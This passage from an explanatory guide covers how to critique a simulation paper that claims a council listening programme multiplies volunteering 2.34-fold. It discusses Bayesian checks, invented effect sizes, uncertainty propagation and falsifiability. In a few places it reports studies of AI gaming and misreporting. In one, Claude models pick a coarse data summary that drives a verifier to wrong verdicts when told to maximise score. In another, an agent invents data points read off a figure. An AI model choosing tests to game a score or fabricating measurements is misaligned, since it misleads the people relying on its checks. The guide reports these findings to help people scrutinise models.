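Everything up to this point shows where the 2.34 came from. To find out whether the programme works, somebody needs data from towns.

In the town where volunteering rose from 2.0 to 3.1 hours, a general rise of 55% unrelated to the programme fits the data as well as the user's tuned model does, and it uses one parameter instead of three.

The two models make different predictions about towns that had no programme. Suppose a neighbouring town without one went from 2.1 to 3.2 hours over the same period, a factor of about 1.52. If the same general rise happened in both towns, the programme accounts for only a factor of 1.55/1.52, or an increase of about 2%. If the neighbour had stayed at 2.1, that would count against the rival model. A single pair of towns wouldn't settle the question, but it would provide evidence that the simulated towns don't.

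For the last step, the user would have to write down a prediction for towns whose records weren't used to build the model, then check it against those records. No such records exist for the listening programme. A critic should say so, and could suggest that the council first run the programme in a few randomly chosen neighbourhoods and compare them with the rest.

A successful prediction can have the wrong explanation. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulated particle detector and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent got a result that looked right but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted or supported less widely than it claimed. Three of the agents had a measure of early light that separated the particles well at 10 metres, averaging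 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, but both averaged 0.51 at 25 metres.

Rerunning under neighbouring conditions was enough to expose the claims that were too general. Eulig found the other cases by recomputing a measure already known to work, which is possible only when somebody knows the answer. For the listening programme, the equivalent of a longer distance might be a large city, or a town where hardly anyone volunteers before the programme starts.

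### Models fitted to data

Some submissions estimate their parameters from data, often with Bayesian statistics. The user states a prior, which assigns probabilities to the plausible values of each parameter, and software updates those probabilities using the data to produce a posterior. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) points out that having a posterior means little, because any proper prior leads to one, however uninformative the data are. If the posterior for a parameter matches its prior, the data added no information about that parameter.

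A standard measure of the difference, which *From Mice to Trains* (2026) gives in this form, is posterior contraction:

contraction = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

A value near 1 means the data removed most of the uncertainty, and a value near 0 means they removed almost none. Suppose the user gives the logarithms of the three multipliers independent normal priors of equal width. The only data are one town's accurately measured rise from 2.0 to 3.1 hours, and the model attributes the whole rise to the programme.

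| Quantity (log scale) | Contraction |
|---|---|
| Product of the three multipliers | about 1 |
| Each multiplier separately | about 0.33 |
| Listening relative to network | 0 |

The data determine only the product of the listening and recruitment parameters, so the user can't tell from them which mechanism matters more. The software will still report a precise-looking estimate for each.

Serious models also rely on priors for some of their values. *Fast approximate Bayesian inference of HIV indicators using PCA adaptive Gauss-Hermite quadrature* (Howes, Stringer and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that more than 35 countries use to estimate HIV rates by district. Two of the model's values, the average duration of a recent infection and the share of long-term infections misclassified as recent, depend strongly on priors set for the particular survey. This doesn't necessarily make the district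 estimates unreliable, but presenting those two values as findings of the model would be a mistake.

Researchers can also calculate contraction before collecting real data. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) calculated it from 1,000 simulated data sets for a small language experiment. Contraction averaged 0.69 and sometimes fell below 0.5, which suggests that the experiment might be too small.

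A wrong model can produce a narrow posterior around a wrong value, so high contraction doesn't show that the model is right. A posterior predictive check tests for this kind of problem. The user draws parameter values from the posterior, runs the model with them to generate fake data sets, and compares these with the real data on some statistic, such as the average, the spread or the largest value. If the real data would be unusual among the fake data sets, the model doesn't fit the data in that respect.

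Suppose the council has records from 40 towns that ran the programme, with an average of 3.1 hours and a standard deviation of 0.5. The listening model multiplies each town's hours by 1.55, which also raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.78. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated sets of 40 towns would vary as little as the real ones. The model matches the average but overstates the spread, which suggests that volunteering rose by about an hour in every town rather than in proportion to its earlier level.

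A failed check can mean that the model is unable to produce such data or that the software estimated the posterior badly, according to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026). Passing doesn't prove that the posterior is correct. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulation-Based Inference* that a posterior that had wrongly collapsed onto the single best-fitting value might pass perfectly.

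Simulation-based calibration tests the software. The user picks "true" parameter values from the prior, generates data from them, fits the model to those data, and records where the true value ranks among draws from the posterior. If the software works, the ranks should be spread evenly after many repetitions. This is a more careful version of feeding the three multipliers into synthetic towns and checking that a procedure recovers them, and has the same limitation. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, say that it can't reveal a mismatch between the model and the process behind real data. They also show that the usual version will pass software that ignores the data and returns the prior. Adding a test quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood, fixes the second problem.

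Passing simulation-based calibration may be a sign of good engineering, and a critic should give a paper credit for that, but the listening model could pass too.

### Automated critics

Choosing a statistic for a posterior predictive check takes some knowledge of the subject. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to make that choice. GPT-4 Turbo read a description of the data and the code of a statistical model, then wrote test statistics as short Python functions. Ordinary code calculated each statistic on the real data and on data simulated from the statistical model, and kept only the discrepancies that were too large to attribute to chance. Because the language model proposed many statistics, the system applied a stricter threshold to each one to reduce the risk that some would pass by chance.

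In one experiment, Li and colleagues generated radon readings that depended on uranium levels and on which floor the reading came from. They added two irrelevant columns, county and soil, and gave the critic a model that left out the floor. Of 20 proposed criticisms, five survived the filter. Four correctly said radon varied by floor, and the fifth correctly said the model got the range of readings wrong, without saying why. A language model without the filter gave generic advice, and another model acting on that advice often added every available column, including the irrelevant ones.

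When there were no faults to find, CriticAL's rate of false alarms stayed close to the threshold the researchers had set. Its criticisms also helped a language model improve on models written by human experts, and the revised versions did better by more than two standard errors on 82% of data sets. This is old technology by now, but it still makes sense to use a language model to suggest possible faults and a calculation to check whether they are real. The method needs real data, so it couldn't have been used on the listening paper.

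Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, studied a much more common check, whether the program runs. They collected 200 statistical programs with errors such as assuming a bell curve for data full of outliers. Unit tests, which here checked that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format, caught none of them. Posterior predictive checks, diagnostics of the fitting software and predictive accuracy on unused data together caught 88%, with false alarms on 2% of the correct programs.

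The 88% detection rate applies only when the checker already has a correct program for comparison. Without one, the rate was 62%, or 78% when the system also tried a small library of standard rival models. Simulation-based calibration alone detected 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

Xu and colleagues then asked language models to repair faulty programs. Models given the diagnostics fixed 46%, those told only that the program might be wrong fixed 36%, and those told that all the unit tests had passed fixed 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 75% to 25% with that false assurance, but each model attempted only a few repairs, so the pooled figures are more reliable. Newer models may be harder to mislead. Still, users often mention that their code runs without errors, which could make a critic less likely to look for deeper problems.

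In physics, a critic can also check results against laws that hold for any input. Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, built a system of agents that simulates how crystal grains grow in metals. One agent, the Skeptic, rejects finished runs that break physical rules, such as those where the number of grains rises when it should only fall. Of 25 tasks, 19 produced usable runs, and 15 of those passed.

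The same project includes a harmless case of a simulation returning its own input. The researchers entered an activation energy of 0.230 electronvolts, and 1,000 runs returned 0.228 after a correction for the limited size of the simulations. They present this as a check that the system works, not as a discovery about copper. The listening paper's 2.34 would be unobjectionable if it were presented the same way. Critics of that paper have a harder task because volunteering has few laws as firm as the conservation of mass.

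### Who chooses the test

A critic must choose which ranges to vary, which statistic to compare, and which rival model to fit. Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, show how much can depend on such choices. In their experiments, a fixed program called a verifier checked whether a library of candidate terms could explain some simulated data. The verifier received only a numerical summary of the data. An agent could choose among 12 permitted summaries, some much coarser than others, but could change nothing else.

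The agent's scoring favored definite verdicts, and a confident rejection could score higher than a correct identification. The library contained the right equation in 1,500 of 1,800 cases, but always choosing the highest-scoring summary made the verifier reject the library in all 1,500.

Claude models then made the choice themselves, under different instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 2 wrong verdicts in 180 cases when asked to be accurate, 174 when asked to maximise the score, and 179 when asked to report missing physics. Yet when asked in a separate prompt which summary was least trustworthy, it usually named the coarse one behind these errors. The models came from one company and were answering single multiple-choice questions, so the results don't measure how critics behave in long conversations. But "report missing physics" is close to "find what's wrong with this simulation", and a critic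 given the second instruction could pick whichever test makes sound work look bad.

Accepting a verdict only when four summaries agreed cut the errors to 3 in 1,800 but left 362 cases undecided. Always using one fixed, detailed summary gave 41 errors and 317 undecided cases. On a second benchmark, the fixed summary got all 900 cases right, while the agreement rule left 255 undecided. Neither rule is clearly better, but both prevent anyone from choosing a summary after seeing the verdicts. The equivalent for the listening paper would be to choose the ranges and the rival model before running anything, and to report every result.

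### What the tests miss

These tests will not find a cause that nobody put in the model. Suppose a community centre opened in the pilot town in the same month as the programme. The model has no parameter for the centre, so the tests cannot vary it. The Sobol indices, including those for interactions, will still account for 100% of the variance, because they divide up the variation in the model's output, not the variation in the town.

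Rival models can also share a mistake. For example, councils may tend to start listening programmes in towns where volunteering is already growing. If a model with the programme and a model without it both assume that councils chose their towns at random, the one with the programme would fit better even if the programme did nothing. Xu and colleagues list this among the failures of their own method, because no predictive test can distinguish two programs that make the same predictions, even if one reverses cause and effect. Agreement between tests doesn't help if they all miss the same error. In the three errors that survived Oikonomou and Raonic's agreement rule, all four summaries agreed on the wrong answer, and so did the more detailed reference that the researchers used for comparison.

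Many people paste in a paper without the code, but a critic can still check the arithmetic. If the text gives multipliers of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 and a result of 2.34, the match is a strong sign that the program only multiplies them. If the reported result were 2.9, something else would be affecting it, possibly an interaction between the mechanisms or a bug, and the critic would have to ask for the code to find out which. The critic could write its own version from the paper's description, but a fault in that version might be the critic's mistake rather than the paper's.

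## Invented effect sizes and chains of multipliers

Nobody measured the 1.5 multiplier in the listening paper. The user asked the chatbot how much more time people give when they feel heard, and it answered that an increase of around 50% would be reasonable. It then wrote `treated * 1.5` into the code. The program printed a ratio of 2.34, and the user put that ratio at the top of the paper, with two decimal places and no mention that the chatbot had only called the 50% reasonable.

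The decimals come from multiplying 1.5 by 1.3 by 1.2, and would be there even if all three numbers were badly wrong. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) explains why polishing a result can't make up for this. Information about the world enters an analysis through its primary data, meaning the record that was in contact with the thing studied. The listening paper has no primary data. Later steps, such as drawing a better figure or asking a model to grade the result, can preserve information from primary data or lose some of it, but they can't add any unless they bring in new evidence.

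Checking the code against the paper doesn't help either. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that extracts the equations from simulation code and compares them with the intended ones. It caught 1,286 of 1,313 deliberate changes to the physics. A similar checker would pass the listening code because it multiplies by 1.5, as its paper specifies.

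### Where each number came from

The provenance of a number is where it came from. A critic can list the constants in a program and put each one in a row of this table.

| Provenance | Example for the listening multiplier | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Measured here | The council logged hours in visited and unvisited streets | Who measured it, on how many people, and against what comparison |
| Published for a similar case | A study of home visits in another town | Whether the source contains the number, and how similar the case is |
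| Stated guess | "We assume 1.5, but it could be 0.75 or 3" | Whether the range reaches the final result |
| No source | `treated * 1.5` | Whether the user knows where it came from |

All three multipliers and the baseline of 2.0 hours belong in the last row, although the baseline cancels out of the ratio. The number of towns needs no source because it is a setting, not a claim about the world.

A user who hears this may go back to the chatbot and ask for references. The work it cites may not exist, or may not contain the number. The hardest bad citation to catch is a real study that contains the number but doesn't support the way the simulation uses it. Suppose a survey found that residents who feel heard volunteer 1.5 times as many hours as those who don't. Perhaps officials pay more attention to people who volunteer, so that volunteering leads to feeling heard. And even if feeling heard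 raises a person's hours by half, the programme would have to change that feeling in every resident to raise the town's average by half. If it changed one resident in five, the average would rise by 10%.

One source can also yield several numbers. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) describes two US agencies that took the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide from the same literature review. One averaged all the estimates and got $33. The other kept only the newer studies, separated them by a key assumption, and got $40 and $68. So a critic should ask how the author chose the number, as well as where it appears.

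"Measured" numbers need checking too if an AI model did the measuring. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), an AI agent asked to read experimental data points off a published figure ignored some points and made up others. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight language models to rescore the student essays from an education study that had found an effect size of 0.44 with human scorers. The estimated effect changed with the choice of model.

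### How good a chatbot's guesses are

The 1.5 is a chatbot's guess, so it matters how well chatbots guess. Most of the evidence comes from Fermi estimation, working out a rough answer from things one roughly knows. A typical question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania.

For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open-weight models. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12% to 34% of the questions and off by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%.

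Combining thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, whereas thirty independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. A model tends to make the same mistake on a question every time, and different models often err in the same direction. Discussion between copies of a model made their answers converge but left the shared error in place. So if a user asks three chatbots about listening and gets 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, the agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

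These were fairly small models, and many of the answers ran into the millions. A multiplier that probably lies near 1 leaves less room for a huge error, but small errors matter more there, because a programme is useless if its multiplier is 1.0 and very good if it is 1.5.

A chatbot can also give a range, and a 90% range should contain the truth nine times out of ten. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using a benchmark called FermiEval and small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models' 99% ranges contained the truth about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence made almost no difference, as GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time at a stated 90% and 64% at a stated 99%. Epstein and colleagues corrected this by measuring how far the ranges missed on questions with known answers and widening new ranges to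 match. To correct the listening multipliers in the same way, a critic would need measured effects from similar programmes, and could use those effects instead of the multipliers.

Newer models do better, though not always well. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numbers that appeared in later news, and let them search older articles first. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the true number. Most models exceeded 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and fell below 65% when it was above 100,000. More reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73% but had no consistent effect on GPT-5.1.

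*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested nine of the latest models. Each model designed heating experiments on a simulated material, fitted a simulator to the readings, and gave 95% ranges for the material's properties. In some tasks the simulator it fitted left out a piece of real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. In those tasks, seven of the models gave ranges that contained the true value only 20% to 62% of the time. The ranges from GPT-6 Astra contained it 94% of the time, and those from Claude Fable 5.2 contained it 99% of the time.

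Asking the models for wider ranges didn't help. Astra and Fable succeeded mainly by designing experiments, such as gentle heating, in which the flawed simulator was still accurate. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, against 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that reads the listening paper can't run an experiment on a town, so its ranges probably deserve less trust than those scores suggest.

The chat that produced the 1.5 is also a poor place to ask whether 1.5 is right, because models tend to be more overconfident in answers presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers asked models how confident they were in each of four answers. Only one could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to between 198% and 315% when the researchers presented the answers as the model's own, and between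 135% and 243% when they presented them as the user's.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose the user now labels the multipliers as guesses and gives each a 90% range of a factor of two either way. The range for listening is then 0.75 to 3, where a value below 1 would mean that visits put people off, which is possible. How does this affect the 2.34?

On a log scale, each multiplier has a range of plus or minus log 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the ranges add in quadrature, which means taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

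- combined log range = √((log 2)² + (log 2)² + (log 2)²) = √3 × log 2
- combined factor = 2^√3 ≈ 3.3
- 90% range = 2.34 / 3.3 to 2.34 × 3.3, or about 0.7 to 7.8

If the errors are fully shared, nothing cancels. The combined factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the range runs from about 0.3 to 19. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since one agreeable chatbot supplied all three numbers in the same conversation. If each multiplier follows a bell curve on the log scale, the results are:

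| Errors in the multipliers | 90% range of the ratio | Chance that volunteering falls | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in the paper | 2.34 | 0% | 2.34 |
| Independent | 0.7 to 7.8 | 12% | 3.1 |
| Fully shared | 0.3 to 19 | 25% | 5.2 |

Both ranges include 1, or no effect, even though the paper reports a p-value below 0.001.

The average in the last column rises as the ranges widen, because the ratio can't fall below zero but can rise a long way. A user who follows the advice to "include uncertainty" and reports the average will therefore get a bigger headline number than before. The median stays at 2.34 in every row, so reporting the median with the range is safer.

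### Counting one process twice

The paper treats recruitment by friends ("network") and seeing results ("feedback") as separate mechanisms. But a resident may hear about the new playground from a friend who helped build it, and that conversation may be why they join and why they stay. If both names describe a single process that multiplies hours by 1.3, the product should be 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95, an increase of 95% rather than the 134% the paper reports.

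The problem is worse if the 1.5 comes from a study of a whole listening programme. The researchers would have counted everyone who volunteered, including the recruited friends and the people who stayed because they saw results. The 1.5 already includes all three mechanisms, so it is the total effect.

One way to check for double counting is to ask which quantity each multiplier changes. Hours per resident equal the share of residents who volunteer times the hours each volunteer gives. Recruiting friends and keeping people who would otherwise have left both raise the share. When two multipliers change the same quantity, the user needs a reason to think the second would still have its full effect after the first. It also helps to ask what someone could count in a real town to tell the two effects apart. If the user can't think of anything, the paper should use one multiplier for both.

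### Comparing the number with measured effects

A critic can also ask whether anyone has measured an effect this large. Researchers often compare studies with different outcomes using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. In the listening code, the difference is 2.68 hours and the spread averages about 0.9 hours, so d is about 3. The writing programme whose essays the eight models scored had a d of 0.44.

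That comparison is crude because the outcomes are unrelated, averages for whole towns vary less than scores for individual students (which makes d larger), and the user invented the spread as well. Still, a d of 3 is reason to look for measured effects of home visits or recruitment drives on volunteering. If the critic doesn't know of any, it should say so and not supply another number from memory.

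Even published effects can be too large. Suppose a programme raises volunteering by 10%, and researchers study it in groups so small that the standard error is 10 percentage points. An estimate has to reach about 20% to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant increases, every published estimate will be at least about twice the true effect, and the average one will be around 25%.

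Even without that filter, the size of an effect depends on how researchers analyse the data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language-model pipeline reanalysed published studies. It came within 0.05 of the original d in 24% of the 169 studies where it produced an effect size. On a smaller set that people had also reanalysed, the pipeline matched the original effect size in 40% of studies and the original qualitative conclusion in 95%, while the people matched the size in 28% and the conclusion in 83%. Some mismatches may come from mistakes in the reanalyses, and they don't show that the original effects were inflated. But the results suggest that the direction of a published effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

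Peer review doesn't guarantee that an estimate is sound either. Retraction Watch (2025) reported the retraction of a *Nature* paper on the economic damage from climate change, which had already been cited 168 times. Critics noted that its projected loss of 62% of world GDP by 2100 was about three times larger than similar earlier estimates. When they removed faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan, the result was close to those estimates. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the paper understated its uncertainty by ignoring correlations between regions, which is the same mistake as treating shared errors as independent. The authors' revised analysis lowered the projected mid-century loss only from 19% to 17%, with a wider range. *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2025) reports that the authors accepted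 responsibility and said they would submit a new version.

### When guessing is legitimate

The user could rightly object that planners guess all the time, and that a council would never act if it waited to measure everything. Guesses are a normal part of Fermi estimates and of expert elicitation, in which an analyst asks several knowledgeable people for their estimates and ranges. But the author should label the guesses and carry their ranges through to the answer.

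The Drake equation shows how much this can change. It estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The factors are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each of those systems, the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and how many years a civilisation stays detectable. People often use a single best guess for each factor and get a large N, which makes it puzzling that we see no other civilisations.

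Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single guess for each factor, which implicitly claims certainty. Their toy example multiplies nine factors to get the chance of intelligent life at a given star, and each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its middle value, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 stars with intelligent life on average, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

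The mean in the toy example is still 100, but the median is only about 9, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. With ranges meant to reflect actual scientific knowledge, Sandberg and colleagues get a mean of 27 million civilisations, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that N is below 1.

Their ranges are guesses too. The result depends mostly on the rate at which life begins, and they give that rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They are open about this, and they centre the guess on a high rate, which works against their conclusion. They also have to assign each requirement to a single factor to avoid counting it twice, and scientists disagree about which requirements belong under "habitable" and which are part of life beginning. But they conclude only that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us. Wide guesses can support a claim about how little we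 know much more easily than they can support a 2.34-fold increase.

### Guesses in climate economics

Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, is much more critical of this kind of exercise. He criticizes integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the climate with a model of the economy. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The models need a damage function, which gives the loss of GDP for each degree of warming. Pindyck writes that the function in one leading model "is made up out of thin air".

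Some modellers reply that they can give the uncertain parameters probability distributions and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck answers that this teaches us nothing if the distributions and the equation are both arbitrary. For example, replacing the squared temperature in the damage function with a cubed one greatly changes the expected loss. The listening model has the same weakness. If its three effects add instead of multiplying, the ratio is 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.0, and varying the multipliers would not reveal that. Multiplication is easier to justify in the Drake equation, because multiplying successive fractions is how one counts what is left.

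By Pindyck's argument, neither the 2.34 nor the range of 0.7 to 7.8 is a finding. A critic can still use the range to show that the paper's conclusion doesn't follow even if every guess is right to within a factor of two. Giving the range to the council as an estimate would be a mistake.

Pindyck also points out that a single input can determine a model's answer. Two well-known studies estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 and at over $200 a tonne, mainly because they used different discount rates, the rates at which a model reduces the value of future harm. Once someone has picked the rate, he writes, the model is "almost a distraction". He would prefer to ask experts for the probabilities of a few catastrophic outcomes and use them in a calculation that anyone can follow. His illustration has a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP, a 10% chance of losing 30%, and a 5% chance of losing 50%,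 for an expected loss of 7.5%. These numbers are also guesses, but readers can easily see that they are.

Metcalf and Stock defend the models, arguing that regulators need a number and that leaving one out amounts to using zero, which is certainly wrong. A US appeals court took that view in 2008, when it rejected a fuel-economy rule that had put no value on cutting emissions. Metcalf and Stock also expect research to improve the damage functions. They summarize Weyant's *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017) as arguing that the uncertainty comes more from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than from flaws in the models. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) partly answers the complaint about arbitrary functions by averaging nine damage functions, weighted by how well each fits the data.

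These replies give little support to the listening paper. There was strong independent evidence that climate damage isn't zero, but nobody has recorded any effect of the programme, so "no effect" remains a serious possibility. There are also no data for weighting rival versions of the model.

The council still has to decide, and it could start by working out how large an effect would justify the cost. Suppose the town's 5,000 residents volunteer a total of 120,000 hours a year. If the programme costs £60,000 a year and the council values an hour at £10, the programme pays for itself with 6,000 extra hours, a rise of 5%. That claim is much easier to investigate than a rise of 134%.

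In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) suggests using minimax regret when no probability distribution is credible. For each option, the council works out the most it could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight, then picks the option with the smallest such loss. Adopting a useless programme would waste £60,000. If the 2.34 were right, turning the programme down would forgo about £1.5 million, so under this rule the council would adopt it. But that recommendation depends entirely on the invented number. If the largest credible effect were a rise of less than 10%, the council would turn the programme down.

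## Theories that call themselves falsifiable

The listening paper has a section headed "Falsifiable predictions" that contains only one, that real towns will respond as the simulated ones did "once resonance is reached". A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. If the user decides that one prediction looks thin, asks the chatbot for more, and pastes in a list of six, the theory may still be compatible with every possible observation.

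### What Popper required

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous. As a young man in Vienna, he worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories* (Popper, 1962), Popper recalls telling Adler about a child's case that didn't seem to fit the theory. Adler explained it at once, though he had never seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

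Popper objected that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. It could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. According to the theory, both men feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, the second that he dares to attempt the rescue. Adler's admirers were impressed that the theory always fitted, but Popper came to think that this was its flaw.

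Einstein's theory of gravity was different. It implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so that stars near the sun's edge would appear slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. Astronomers went to look in 1919. If they had found that the shift was definitely absent, Popper writes, the theory would have been refuted, and an absent shift is what everybody before Einstein would have expected. (A footnote admits that this is a little too simple, since older physics can account for about half of the shift.)

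From this he concluded that a confirmation should count only when the prediction was risky, meaning that someone who didn't know the theory would have expected the prediction to fail. He also thought that testability comes in degrees, and that the more a theory forbids, the better it is. A theory's supporters can always rescue it after a failed prediction by adding an assumption, but each rescue lowers its scientific standing.

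### Predictions that rule out almost nothing

The six predictions on the user's new list are all weak, for different reasons.

| Prediction | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Volunteering will rise in some towns" | Every rival theory predicts this too |
| "Participation will grow over time" | With no threshold or date, a 1% rise in ten years would count |
| "Towns will respond once resonance is reached" | If a town doesn't respond, the user can say it hasn't reached resonance |
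| "Community coherence will deepen" | Nobody has said how to measure coherence |
| "If every town in the country listened at once, volunteering would double" | Nobody can run the test |
| "The pilot town will average about 3.1 hours" | The user already knew this figure and tuned the multipliers to it |

Some of these predictions are easy to repair. The user could no longer use "resonance" to explain away a failed prediction if they defined it in advance by something other than volunteering, for example as the point at which staff have visited 70% of homes. "Coherence" could be defined as the average answer to a survey question. The last prediction can't be repaired, because the user has already seen the result.

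The user can still defend the heading. "Volunteering will rise in some towns" is literally falsifiable, because it would be false if volunteering fell everywhere. A critic would be wrong to deny this, but can object that the prediction is very unlikely to turn out false, and can estimate that probability.

### How far a prediction can move a belief

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the odds on the theory by this ratio gives the new odds once the observation has come in:

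new odds = old odds × P(observation | theory true) / P(observation | theory false)

Suppose a councillor gives the listening theory a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Prediction | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering will rise in some towns | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
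| Randomly chosen towns gain at least 30% over controls within six months | 0.60 | 0.05 | 57% | 4.5% |

If the second prediction succeeds, the ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%. If it fails, the ratio is 0.40/0.95, about 0.42, which lowers the probability to 4.5%.

The 0.90 in the first row may look harsh, but if four towns are each as likely to go up as down, at least one will go up 94% of the time. A failure of that prediction would be informative, since it would halve the councillor's belief. It just isn't likely to happen whether the theory is true or false. Averaged over both possible outcomes, the first prediction would reduce the councillor's uncertainty by about 0.002 bits and the second by about 0.13 bits, roughly 60 times as much. (One bit is what a person learns from the toss of a fair coin.)

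Using 0.60 is generous to the user because it allows for the theory being broadly right about a smaller effect, or for the trial going badly. Someone who believed in a 2.34-fold increase should be nearly certain of a 30% gain. With that probability set at 0.95, success would raise belief in the theory to 68% and failure would cut it to 0.6%. A user who prefers 0.60 is already conceding part of the paper's headline claim.

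A critic who offers these numbers is doing what the user did with the multipliers, so the numbers need the same labels and checks. If the 0.05 should have been 0.20, success would raise the belief only to 25% instead of 57%, which is still far higher than success on the first prediction could raise it.

### Risky predictions and severe tests

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who broadly agreed with Popper, used an invented theory of the weather to explain what makes a prediction risky. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978), the theory first predicts that it will rain sometime next April, and nobody is impressed when it does. A correct prediction of more rain in April than in May doesn't impress anyone either, even with p below 0.001. If the theory correctly predicts rain on exactly seven days, people might take notice, though it could be luck. If it names the seven days,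 they become seriously interested. If it also gets the amount of rain on each day about right, they conclude that there must be a lot to it. The listening paper's result is like the April-and-May prediction in that it has a direction and a very small p-value, and its towns are simulated.

Meehl adds that Bayesians make the same point when they ask for an observation with low "expectedness", which is its overall probability before anyone looks. In the councillor's case, that probability is 90.5% for the first prediction and 10.5% for the second.

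A larger study doesn't fix a weak prediction and can make it weaker. Meehl pointed this out in 1967, and the blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) explains why it is easy to miss. Better measurements make the test harder when physicists predict a particular value, because they leave less room for error, but more data make it easier when psychologists predict only that one group will score higher. Hardly any cause has an effect of exactly zero, so a big enough study will find a significant difference in one direction or the other, and a worthless theory will predict the right direction about half the time. The likelihood ratio for a correct direction is then at most 1/0.5 = 2, which takes the councillor from 10% to at most 18%, however many towns are in the study.

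The user doesn't have to predict an exact number. The same post argues that physics-like laws of human behaviour are gross oversimplifications, and that social scientists do better to build the best model they can and keep replacing it. Meehl preferred exact values, but where a field can't supply them he would accept a range such as "at least 30%", an ordering or the shape of a curve.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's approach doesn't use a starting belief. Her minimal requirement, in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019), is that a claim hasn't passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it. An earlier definition of hers, which *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* quotes, makes a test severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass it. By that standard, a prediction is no test if a false theory would pass it 90% of the time, and a fairly good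 test if a false theory would pass it 5% of the time. This helps in a conversation with the user, who would probably dispute the councillor's 10% but could agree on whether the test was severe without settling that figure.

How severe a trial is depends partly on its size, and here a critic can calculate instead of guessing. Suppose towns without the programme average 2.0 hours and towns in both groups vary by 0.5 hours, as the baselines do in the user's code. The chance of seeing a gain of 30% or more is then:

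| Towns in each group | If the programme does nothing | If it raises volunteering by half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 75% |
| 5 | 5% | 86% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 99% |

The 0.05 in the councillor's table corresponds to about five towns in each group. These figures account only for chance in which towns end up in which group, not for staff who record hours generously because they want the programme to succeed.

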